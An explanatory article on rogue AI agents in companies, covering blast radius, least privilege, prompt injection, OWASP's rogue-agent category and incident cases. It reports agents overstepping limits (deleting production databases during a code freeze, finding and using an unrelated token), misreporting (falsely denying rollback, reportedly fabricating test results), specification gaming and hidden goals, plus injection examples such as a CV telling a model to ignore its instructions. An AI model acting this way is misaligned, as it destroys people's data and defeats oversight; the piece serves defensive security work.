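# Rogue AI agents in organisations: how trust levels and isolation limit the damage

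## What is an AI agent, and what decides how much damage it can do?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that runs a command, queries a database or sends an email. Through these calls, the text the model writes affects other systems. Companies use agents to write software, approve purchases and answer customers. Much of this work happens on production systems, which are the live systems that customers or staff depend on.

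Some agents have acted outside the scope their operators intended. An agent that does this is a rogue agent, whether the cause was a mistake, an outsider's trick or something the model learned in training. How much harm it does depends heavily on what it has the power to do, which the company decides in advance.

### The agent loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as AI models that work on computer systems for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Take a support agent at an online shop. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders in a customer database and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the loop runs like this:

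1. A program around the model, often called the harness, assembles a text from the company's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's email.
2. The model reads the text and writes a request for a tool, in this case a lookup of the kettle order.
3. The harness runs the tool. The tool connects to the database with a credential: a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking and so decides what they may do.
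4. The database returns the order, and the harness adds it to the text.
5. The model reads the longer text and requests the next tool, perhaps a $35 refund. The loop ends when the model writes a reply to the customer instead of another request.

The kettle task takes three or four rounds, but longer jobs take many more. In describing the loop inside its coding agent Codex, OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn (between one user message and the next).

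Up to the third step, the model has only produced text. The credential allows that text to trigger a payment or a deletion. The database checks the credential but not the reason for the request, so it will run the same lookup for a fraud as for an honest complaint.

### Blast radius

An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage, disclose or change before someone stops it. Six cyber security agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, link it closely to what the agent can access. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

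The blast radius depends on four factors. Reach is the set of systems and records that the agent's credentials give it access to. Permission is what the agent may do there, such as only reading records or also deleting them. Speed is how much the agent gets done before someone stops it, and reversibility is how much of that the company can undo.

People tend to underrate the last two, speed and reversibility. A typical deployment has no limit to stop an agent from making 10,000 calls in a minute, according to *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on Microsoft's open-source blog (mosiddi, 2026). The five countries' agencies warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a small case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and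 the assistant could not reverse it.

Some invented figures show how the factors combine. Suppose the shop has 200,000 customers, an average order of $80 and about 40 customer emails an hour. The agent can make 120 tool calls a minute, and staff take 45 minutes to notice when it goes wrong. In the first set-up, the agent holds a company-wide database key and can refund any amount. In the second, it can read only one customer's record at a time, and the refund tool rejects any refund that would take the total for one email above $50.

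| Invented example | Company-wide key | One record and a refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | All 200,000 customer records | The record of the customer whose email is open |
| Permission | Read, change, delete; refunds of any size | Read only; refunds up to $50 per email |
| Speed | 5,400 tool calls in 45 minutes | 5,400 calls, but only 30 emails to work on |
| Reversibility | A backup restores deleted records, minus the latest changes; leaked data stays leaked | No deleted records to restore; leaked data stays leaked |
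| Worst loss in refunds | $432,000 (5,400 refunds of $80) | $1,500 (30 refunds of $50) |
| Most records leaked | 200,000 | 30 |

The model and its mistake are the same in both columns. In the first column, the agent's permissions let it copy the whole customer table with one query and erase it with one command. Staff who noticed after one minute instead of 45 would therefore prevent most of the refunds but would not save any of the data.

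In the second set-up, a program outside the model has to choose which record to open, based on the account the customer signed in with. If the model chose, an email from someone claiming to be another customer might be enough to open that customer's record. The $50 limit applies per email, so a fraudster with 1,000 accounts could still take $50,000 unless the shop also caps the daily total. The average order is $80, so the limit also makes many honest customers wait for a human to handle their refunds, even when the agent is working properly.

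### Least privilege, trust boundaries and assumed failure

The second set-up applies a rule about fifty years old. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces it to Multics, an early computer system that many people used at the same time. In a 1974 article about Multics, Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles for security. A year later, he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which listed eight. Universities still teach from the tutorial. For example, Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the page with the list.

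One of the eight is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". That reason holds even if the program is not malicious, so a company can apply the rule to an agent without first deciding whether the agent is malicious.

Two of the other principles apply directly to agents. Fail-safe defaults means that a system refuses anything that nobody has expressly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the shop leaves a tool off a list of permitted tools, the agent cannot do part of its job and somebody soon complains, whereas a tool left off a list of forbidden ones stays available, and nobody notices until the agent uses it. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access instead of relying on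 an earlier approval. In a similar scenario to the shop's, the six agencies' guidance describes a support agent that keeps using permissions the system approved at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, uses those old approvals to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Such checks belong at trust boundaries, the places where something the company does not control passes into a part of the system that holds power. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three main ones in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers: where the user's input enters, where the agent's core hands work to a tool, and where the agent contacts outside machines. Every stage of OpenClaw runs with all the privileges of the person who starts the agent, so a fault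 in one stage meets no further barrier.

In the shop, the customer's email crosses one boundary on its way to the model, and the refund request crosses another on its way to the payment system. It is harder to judge whether the email is honest than to compare the refund amount with the limit of 50. That is the main reason to limit an agent's actions rather than try to vet everything it reads.

Network security contributed the practice of assuming that some component has already failed. Companies used to defend the edge of their network and trust whatever was inside it, so an intruder who got past the edge could move around freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the reaction against this to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its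 place on the network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust". Under zero trust, defenders assume that an attacker is already present, so every request needs its own authorisation and each user or program can reach only what it needs. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* describe limits on access as a way to contain the damage from a breach that is inevitable or has probably already happened.

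For agents, this means treating the model itself as a part that may fail. The six agencies recommend that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Current practice is some way behind this advice. The Microsoft post compares most agent frameworks to a computer on which every program runs as root, the administrator account that can do anything.

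### Why agents strain these ideas

Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program whose behaviour is fixed. The maker of a phone app knows what it does and asks for matching permissions, and others can inspect its code. An agent's actions are not fixed in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues write that there is no app or app developer, only a task in ordinary language that can change halfway through. This makes it hard to specify the smallest set of permissions a general-purpose agent needs. The shop's agent is an easy case because its job is narrow.

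The speed of AI agents makes it harder for people to catch their mistakes in time. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy makes perhaps a few dozen bad refunds before a colleague asks about them. Many ordinary safeguards, such as a supervisor's weekly review, implicitly depend on mistakes building up that slowly. The six agencies also observe that agents' logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard for a reviewer to extract anything meaningful from them.

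The problem with the least precedent is prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to ignore its other instructions and approve the CV for interview. The shop's agent is exposed in the same way because customers can write anything in the emails it reads.

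Security engineers have met a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by marking the typed text as data, which the database will then never run as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in its workings separates instructions from data. Training can teach a model to favour its operator's instructions, but it does not create that separation, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

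Poor engineering is only part of the difficulty. A customer's email has to steer the agent, because an agent that ignored everything in it would be useless. But a request to refund the kettle and a request to list other customers' addresses arrive in the same email, in the same kind of English. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation also changes an agent's behaviour by design. They distinguish useful from harmful steering by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

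Attacks have also become subtler. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like routine office correspondence but was meant to make ChatGPT send an employee's name and address to an outsider, and it worked in half of the tests. OpenAI says that filters placed in front of an agent do not usually catch attacks this subtle, because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie.

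The damage from a successful injection again depends on the agent's access. OpenAI, writing about its browser agent Atlas, acknowledges that an agent able to do most of what its user can do in a browser could in principle cause equally broad harm, from forwarding private emails to sending money. David C's article advises designers to imagine that the attacker can use the agent's tools directly. It also cites a simple remedy from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. The shop agent's access to a single customer record follows this rule, because customers may already see their own records. The refund tool breaks it, because customers cannot issue themselves refunds, so the tool needs a cap on refunds.

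### Making misbehaviour rarer and making it less harmful

A company can therefore reduce the risk in two ways. It can make the agent less likely to misbehave by choosing a better-trained model, writing clearer instructions or filtering what the agent reads. It can also reduce the damage when the agent does misbehave by enforcing limits outside the model, which apply regardless of what the model writes.

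Expected loss is the number of tasks multiplied by the chance of misbehaviour per task and the damage each time. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 emails a day and goes badly wrong on one in 100,000, again an invented figure. With the company-wide key and its $432,000 worst case, the expected loss in refunds is $4,320 a day. A model ten times as reliable would reduce that to $432, while keeping the old model and moving to the second set-up would reduce it to $15.

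The calculation assumes that misbehaviour happens at random, but an attacker can keep trying until an attempt works. Suppose a model resists 99% of injected instructions and an attacker can send 300 different emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Christodorescu and colleagues object to using a model as the guard for this reason, because an attacker can search for the one attempt in 100 that the model fails to refuse. A refund ceiling in ordinary code applies the same limit to every attempt.

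Training still matters. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. For the rest, a separate check detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. Training also matters because only the model's own conduct can prevent the harm that limits allow. A $50 refund limit doesn't stop an agent from paying an undeserved $40 refund or sending a rude or false reply.

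The limits on an agent are also software and can have faults. Zhang and colleagues describe a sandbox, a closed computing environment for running an agent's code, that gives no protection because another part of the agent looks up its tools outside it. Anthropic points out that things can still go wrong with a well-trained model if its harness is badly configured, a tool is overly permissive or its environment is exposed. A company that rents its model from a laboratory has little say in how the laboratory trains it, but the company issues the database key itself.

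## When does an AI agent count as rogue?

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025) lists security risks for AI agents. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, published it that December with contributions from more than 100 people. The tenth entry, ASI10, is "Rogue Agents". *Rogue agents*, a lesson from Snyk, which sells security tools, describes these as malicious or compromised agents that "deviate from their intended function or authorized scope" and act harmfully, deceptively or parasitically among other agents or people.

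An agent counts as rogue if it leaves either its authorised scope or its intended function. The shop's refund agent would leave its authorised scope by opening a record it has no permission to access. It would leave its intended function, while staying within its permissions, by refunding $50 to every customer who asked about opening hours.

### How ASI10 differs from hijacked goals and abused privileges

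In ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, an attacker's text redirects the agent. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, describes an email with hidden instructions in *Agentic Security*. When an employee later asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the thread, it instead gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them to the attacker.

ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers cases where an agent has authority it should not have. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service where companies store their code. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover, and an attacker gets that agent to delete a private repository.

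According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a hijacked goal or a tampered component can start an agent's divergence, but ASI10 classes the agent as rogue because of how it acts afterwards. SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM* describes a coding agent that reads a poisoned web page, starts scanning internal files and sending data out, and continues after the page is gone. One way this could happen is that the agent saved the bad instruction as a note, which the harness may include in the model's input in later tasks. Blocking the page would then not stop the agent, so the company has to shut it down, cancel its credentials and restore it from a clean copy.

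PointGuard AI lists five common patterns, which other summaries of the entry fill out with scenarios:

- An agent appears to comply while it pursues a hidden objective.
- An agent takes over a trusted process, for example by rerouting payments. Aikido, another security company, gives the case of an approval agent that silently approves unsafe actions.
- Agents collude, or an agent that can set up new servers makes copies of itself.
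- An agent games the measure it works to. Told to cut costs, it deletes the production backups, because that saves the most money.
- The harmful behaviour continues after its original source has gone.

OWASP's entries overlap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures and matched 451 of them to the list, 350 of them to more than one entry. Its rule for ASI10 also covers agents that attackers operate themselves. This is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the operator's intentions, since an attacker's own agent may be doing just what its operator wants.

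### Narrower and broader meanings

Security writers used the word before this list existed. In 2024 the security company Trend Micro defined rogue AI as systems that act against the interests of their creators, their users or humanity in general, and divided them into three types. Malicious rogues are systems that an attacker installs on someone else's computers. Subverted rogues are a company's own systems that an attacker has turned against their purpose through prompt injection or similar means. Accidental rogues result from human error or the limits of the technology. *Rogue AI*, a later Trend Micro post, pointed out that OWASP's existing list for language models had no entry for misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.

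Trend Micro did not count ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that any language model sometimes produces, as rogue behaviour, but it did count a help chatbot that answered career questions with individual colleagues' salaries. Hallucinations are hard to exclude once a model has tools, because it can act on them. OWASP's example of a rogue agent deleted a live database on the programming platform Replit, and Sotiropoulos attributes the deletion to a maintenance task that the agent hallucinated.

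The six cyber agencies use the term more narrowly. Under "Rogue agents", the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes one compromised agent spreading false information and harmful plans to others. Much of what OWASP calls rogue appears there under "behaviour risks" instead:

- goal misalignment and unintended behaviour
- deceptive behaviour
- emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that the designers did not plan
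- exploitation by malicious actors

An agent told to maximise a system's uptime, for instance, might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies treat that as goal misalignment. The agent is much like OWASP's cost-cutting agent, and it would probably count as accidental in Trend Micro's scheme.

Companies that sell security products tend to use the word broadly. PointGuard AI's *Rogue Agent* counts calling unauthorised tools and reusing credentials beyond their approved scope as rogue behaviour. Entrepreneur's *Your AI Agents Can Go Rogue Without You Knowing* extends the term to systems with unpredictable results. Trend Micro's accidental category of rogue AI included programs that merely had more privileges than anyone intended, and its later post linked rogue AI to "shadow AI", the tools that staff use without approval.

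An agent with too much access could do a lot of damage, but if it has only ever done its job, it has not gone rogue. The company should reduce its access either way. Calling such an agent rogue confuses a hazard with an incident and makes any count of incidents hard to interpret.

### Five causes

The cause of an incident determines what will stop it from happening again. The table uses invented cases from the shop.

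| Cause | Example | What addresses the cause |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's instructions | A customer's email gets the agent to send out another customer's address | Filtering what the agent reads; training it to resist injection |
| An honest mistake | The agent confuses two orders and refunds the wrong one | A better model; clearer instructions |
| A goal pursued by forbidden means | Told to shorten the complaints queue, the agent closes complaints unread | A better-chosen goal, with explicit prohibitions |
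| A hidden goal of the model's own | Training has left the model with an aim of staying in service, so it conceals errors that might get it replaced | Changes to training; tests for concealment |
| An agent nobody approved | An employee connects a personal assistant to the shop's mailbox | A register of approved agents and their keys |

Many recorded cases of harm involved no attacker, though testing focuses mostly on attackers. All 1,054 basic cases in InjecAgent, a set of security tests for agents, start with an attacker's instruction. Kumar and colleagues found 92 registry records with no attacker, and 87 of those involved real harm. The registry covers only what people chose to disclose, so its counts cannot show how often agents fail. The researchers' employer also sells agent-security products.

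Agents can make ordinary, honest mistakes. TechCentral.ie describes *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. In some of the 11 failures it documents, researchers deceived the agents. But agents also took destructive actions and often reported success when they had failed.

The gym-booking assistant is a real case of an agent using forbidden means. It removed another customer from a waiting list and reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted.

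A hidden goal is the hardest cause to prove, because the same action usually has a simpler explanation. The agencies refer to actions that humans "would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive", which leaves the cause open. But they also state that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, including hiding their true capabilities.

Whether an unapproved agent counts as rogue depends on whose intentions matter. It may do exactly what the employee wants, but the company never gave it any scope, so from the company's side everything it does is out of bounds. Sotiropoulos reports that 55% of employees use AI tools without their IT department's approval, although many of those tools will be chatbots that take no actions.

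### What the causes look like in a log

Suppose the shop's log shows that the agent was handling an email from one Mrs Patel when it opened a different Mrs Patel's record and sent out the address in it. An injected instruction, a mix-up over the name or a hidden goal would each leave the same entries in the log. If an employee had lent their password to an unapproved agent, the log would show the employee's name and perhaps no sign of an agent.

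The action log can also look normal. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker uses a trusted procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit records show the agent's valid identity, which delays detection.

Investigators can do better if they also keep what the agent read and remembered. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a rule for recognising a hijacked goal:

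1. Find a goal that departs from the user's original request or goes beyond it.
2. Trace it back to an untrusted source, such as an outside document, a poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent.
3. Trace it forward, to confirm that the agent's later decisions and actions followed from it.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) aims to be more exact by identifying the call in the program's source code, down to the line number, that brought in the malicious data.

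Both methods look for an attacker. If they find no outside source, an attack is less likely, but it is still difficult to tell whether the agent made a mistake, took a forbidden shortcut or pursued a hidden goal. Asking the agent doesn't resolve this, because its explanation is more text from the same model. The logs also need protection. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs.

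### Limits that work whatever the cause

The shop's $50 refund limit works whether the cause is a fraudster's instruction or an arithmetic error. Isolation and cancelling credentials also work in both cases. But an attacker will look for gaps in such limits, like the fraudster with 1,000 accounts, and a capable model with a hidden goal might do the same.

A limit built into the shop's own harness does not restrict an unapproved agent running in someone else's harness. The limit has to be in the database or payment system, where every request arrives. The agencies advise refusing access to any agent or key that is missing from a trusted register. That stops an unknown key, but it may not stop an agent that logs in with an employee's password.

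An agent can also go rogue while staying within its permissions. Snyk's lesson describes a fictional agent called Indexer, which catalogues documents from approved stores so that staff can search them. It reads what looks like an internal memo recommending broader coverage and more weight for popular documents. It then starts following links into other files, which its permissions happen to allow, and ranking rarely opened security warnings lower in search results. Other agents rely on its index, so a compliance review misses a known vulnerability. Investigators find that Indexer used approved tools and valid credentials and violated no policy. Isolation would have limited how far the damage spread, but checking each action separately would not have caught the behaviour.

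### Does the word blame the software?

Some security specialists reject the term. Kranz writes in *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI*, "There is no such thing as rogue AI." Kranz argues that AI products are ordinary software, mostly badly written and poorly secured, and that companies get hurt because they misjudge risks. Kranz adds that Trend Micro has a commercial interest in making the threat sound new. CEPA, a policy institute, likewise blames long-standing faults such as weak authentication, misconfiguration and unpatched software.

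The debate intensified in the summer of 2026, after agents being tested by AI laboratories reached outside systems. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in an article republished by the university that the agents were only improving their scores in an inadequate test. Dooms writes that treating them as if they had human motives shields the company's technical blunders from scrutiny.

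OWASP's language encourages some of this. In the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* launch post, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write of agents showing "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". A month later, Sotiropoulos presented a slide on which deceptive behaviours were described as "not a Terminator movie".

Defining a rogue agent by the scope of its assignment avoids the problem. Zealynx's *Rogue Agent* states that such an agent is "not necessarily malicious or self-aware"; it is rogue because its behaviour differs from what the human thought they were delegating. Anyone can check this by comparing the action with the assignment. Snyk cites a precedent that involved no AI. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital left old code running on one server. Every trade the system made was valid and authorised, but the firm lost $440 million in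 45 minutes.

The definition also does not excuse the operator. An agent can act outside its scope because someone gave it a key it never needed, and a report of the incident should then include both the agent's action and the unnecessary access. Mitchell's remark fits an agent built to find exploits, but a request to attack a test target does not permit the agent to attack other people's servers. The remark fits the gym case poorly, since the user never asked the assistant to remove anyone from a list.

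The critics have a stronger argument about missing information. Kumar and colleagues list the agent's tool access as unknown in all 487 of their records, and in 390 the sources contain no information on whether any safeguard worked. Public reports therefore rarely have enough detail to judge how much of an incident was due to the operator's configuration.

### When nobody wrote the scope down

The larger problem with defining rogue agents by scope is that the scope is often unwritten. An agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a developer who had commented on its proposed change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's operator denies having ordered or reviewed the post. But the operator had supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me".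 Taken literally, those instructions permit the attack, though hardly anyone would say they were meant to.

If an agent's scope isn't written down, it is also easy to redefine after the agent has acted. An operator facing a complaint has a reason to say the agent exceeded its instructions, while the model's supplier has a reason to say it followed them.

Snyk's remedy is a manifest, a machine-readable file that lists what an agent should read, which tools it should use and what it should produce. The software running the agent blocks anything else, even if the agent's permissions would allow it. Indexer's manifest would have named the approved stores, so Indexer's first step outside them would have failed. The manifest would have done less about the search rankings, because ranking documents was Indexer's job. Snyk acknowledges that this use of manifests is immature and that most teams have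 never written down a system's intended behaviour in this form.

No file will cover every case, particularly for a general-purpose agent whose task changes halfway through. In the cases it misses, a reasonable test is whether the operator would have refused the action if asked beforehand. By this test, the gym assistant was rogue, and so was MJ Rathbun if its operator's account is true. However, the test depends on operators answering honestly in hindsight, and surveys rarely apply such a strict test. Polymer, which sells data-protection software, reports that 80% of organisations have experienced "unintended AI behavior", a phrase that could include almost any surprising output.

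## What have misbehaving agents done inside companies, and how often?

In most of the workplace incidents that people have described in detail, a coding agent deleted live data while working on something else. Several of the people affected have published their own accounts, which are worth checking because the press versions contain errors. In October 2026, newspapers blamed an AI agent for a deletion that turned out to have nothing to do with AI.

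### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it on Replit by "vibe coding", which means describing the app in ordinary language and leaving the programming to an agent. The agent had direct access to the app's production database throughout. Lemkin had assumed the test version of the app used a separate database, but Replit then used one database for both the test and production versions.

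Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the system, and had warned the agent about it eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so nothing outside the model would stop a change.

During the freeze, the agent deleted the database, which held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It then falsely told Lemkin that Replit could not return the database to an earlier state. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which describes a rollback that also undoes database changes. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025), although SaaStr writes that the agent's false statement nearly prevented the recovery.

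It isn't clear why the agent did any of this. SaaStr writes that it "panicked" when database queries came back empty, while Sotiropoulos blames a hallucinated maintenance task. The evidence for panic is weak because it comes from the agent's own answers when Lemkin questioned it. SaaStr also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion. The *SaaStr* page in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, adds that the agent reportedly made up test results and data. But SaaStr also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its false statement about rollbacks may just have been a wrong guess.

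Replit responded within days by giving each app separate development and production databases, keeping the agent in the development one by default, and announcing a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr believes the separation would have prevented the deletion, whatever caused it. It is less impressed by the planning mode, which still doesn't enforce a code freeze.

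### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) on the servers of PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

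Nobody had given the agent a key for this, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but it also gave control over everything else in the account, including the production database. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token there if it had known this.

The agent's instructions forbade destructive actions. Crane points to such rules in both Cursor's built-in prompt and PocketOS's project settings, and concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once, without asking for confirmation, although the same deletion made through Railway's website would have been delayed by 48 hours. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,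 explains that the interface treated the agent's request like one from any other program with a valid token.

The two companies disagree about how narrowly Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane says they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. He admits that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work needed. Both could be partly right. A token for managing the live site's web addresses would presumably need access to the live environment, and a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the live database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses, and none of the project or workspace tokens that Abdelwahab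 describes is limited in that way.

The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to stop it. The backups seemed to have gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some of PocketOS's newer customers, whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

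The data could be recovered because Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the founder's 27 April message announcing the recovery, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to those made through its programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups.

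Crane published the account about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew this. It is the best source on what the agent was doing and what the customers went through, but it is unreliable on what Railway still held. Crane says the backups disappeared because Railway stored them on the same volume, and quotes Railway's documentation to that effect. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable. Later press reports added other mistakes. For example, Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, states that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model.

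An agent limited to a fixed set of functions can still misuse one of them, as Snyk's fictional Indexer did. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in recommending that agents use Railway's dedicated connection for AI tools, which offers such a set, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo describes asking the agent built into Railway's product to analyse a connection error. By the customer's account, it deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. The disk held about 400 MB of backups of a production database. Abdelwahab writes that this agent submits every destructive operation for the user's review before carrying it out, but the customer does not mention having approved one.

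### Two deletions that developers described on Reddit

The next two cases come from individual developers, and neither has the second account that makes the PocketOS story checkable.

In July 2026 a developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework a website's comparison pages. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's post in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, with no test database or restricted account, and let it run commands and fix problems in the database's structure without approval. The agent used a tool that empties and rebuilds a scratch database, and gave it the live database by mistake.

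The tool reset all 22 tables, deleting the site's users, reviews, likes and nearly 130 catalogue entries. Two tables disappeared because the tool rebuilt the database from an outdated plan that omitted them. Backups and other sources held most of the information, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. It was a personal project, so no company lost business.

Unlike Replit's agent, this one reported the damage promptly and accurately. Within minutes it wrote that it needed to stop and check for harm, and then that it had destroyed the database. An honest report helps the owner recover by showing immediately what to restore, but this one came after the tables were gone.

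The evidence for the second case is much weaker. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, from September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The story comes from a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted, and TechRadar uses the word "allegedly". If the post was accurate, the agent was working on the original files with permission to delete them, when it could have worked on a copy. A later TechRadar article calls the files a personal project, which would make this another case from outside a workplace.

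### The Swedish television series

On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had erased a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition due to start the next month. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the claim that the production company, Mastiff, gave an agent access to the server holding the finished edit, and that the agent permanently deleted the project, destroying many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI. English-language outlets picked the story up the same day, including TechRadar in *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

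Five days later, TV4 had investigated and found that a person deleted the show by mistake and that a backup then failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* also reports TV4's denial that AI was responsible. The raw footage survives, so editors can cut the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

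TV4's programme director gave this explanation on the record after an investigation, so it counts for more than the claims of anonymous sources, although TV4 might prefer a dull explanation to an embarrassing one. The loss of the series does not belong in a list of agent incidents, but it shows how much of the damage in such stories has nothing to do with AI. The headlines blamed an agent for what was done by a person with the power to delete the only finished copy.

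### Why the available counts do not give a rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, including Agent Guardian, so it benefits if people think such cases are common. That doesn't make the cases false, and a collection of this size is useful for learning what kinds of failure occur.

The 188 cases cannot be used to work out how often agents go wrong, because nobody has published how many tasks agents carried out. If the agents in those cases and comparable agents with no incidents carried out a million tasks in total, the failure rate would be about one in 5,300. For a billion tasks, it would be about one in 5.3 million.

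The count of 188 is also uncertain. Kumar and colleagues found only 92 records without an attacker, about half as many, in their registry of public disclosures. The gap probably reflects where each team looked and what it accepted as damage more than how agents behave. News reports can inflate a count, and anyone who built a list from them in mid-October 2026 would have included the Swedish series. Counts can also miss incidents, because a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anybody. The Railway customer's lost disk appears in a support thread with no replies.

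Surveys reach some of the companies that never publish their incidents. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) covers a survey from Dataiku, which sells a platform for building, running and overseeing AI models and agents. The headline figure is the share of UK firms that say an agent has gone rogue and affected their business or customers. This is stricter than Polymer's "unintended AI behavior" because the behaviour must have had an effect. But even specialists use "rogue" in several senses, and the headline figure comes without a definition. One manager could reasonably answer yes because a chatbot quoted the wrong delivery date, while another could answer no because the IT department restored a deleted database before management heard about it.

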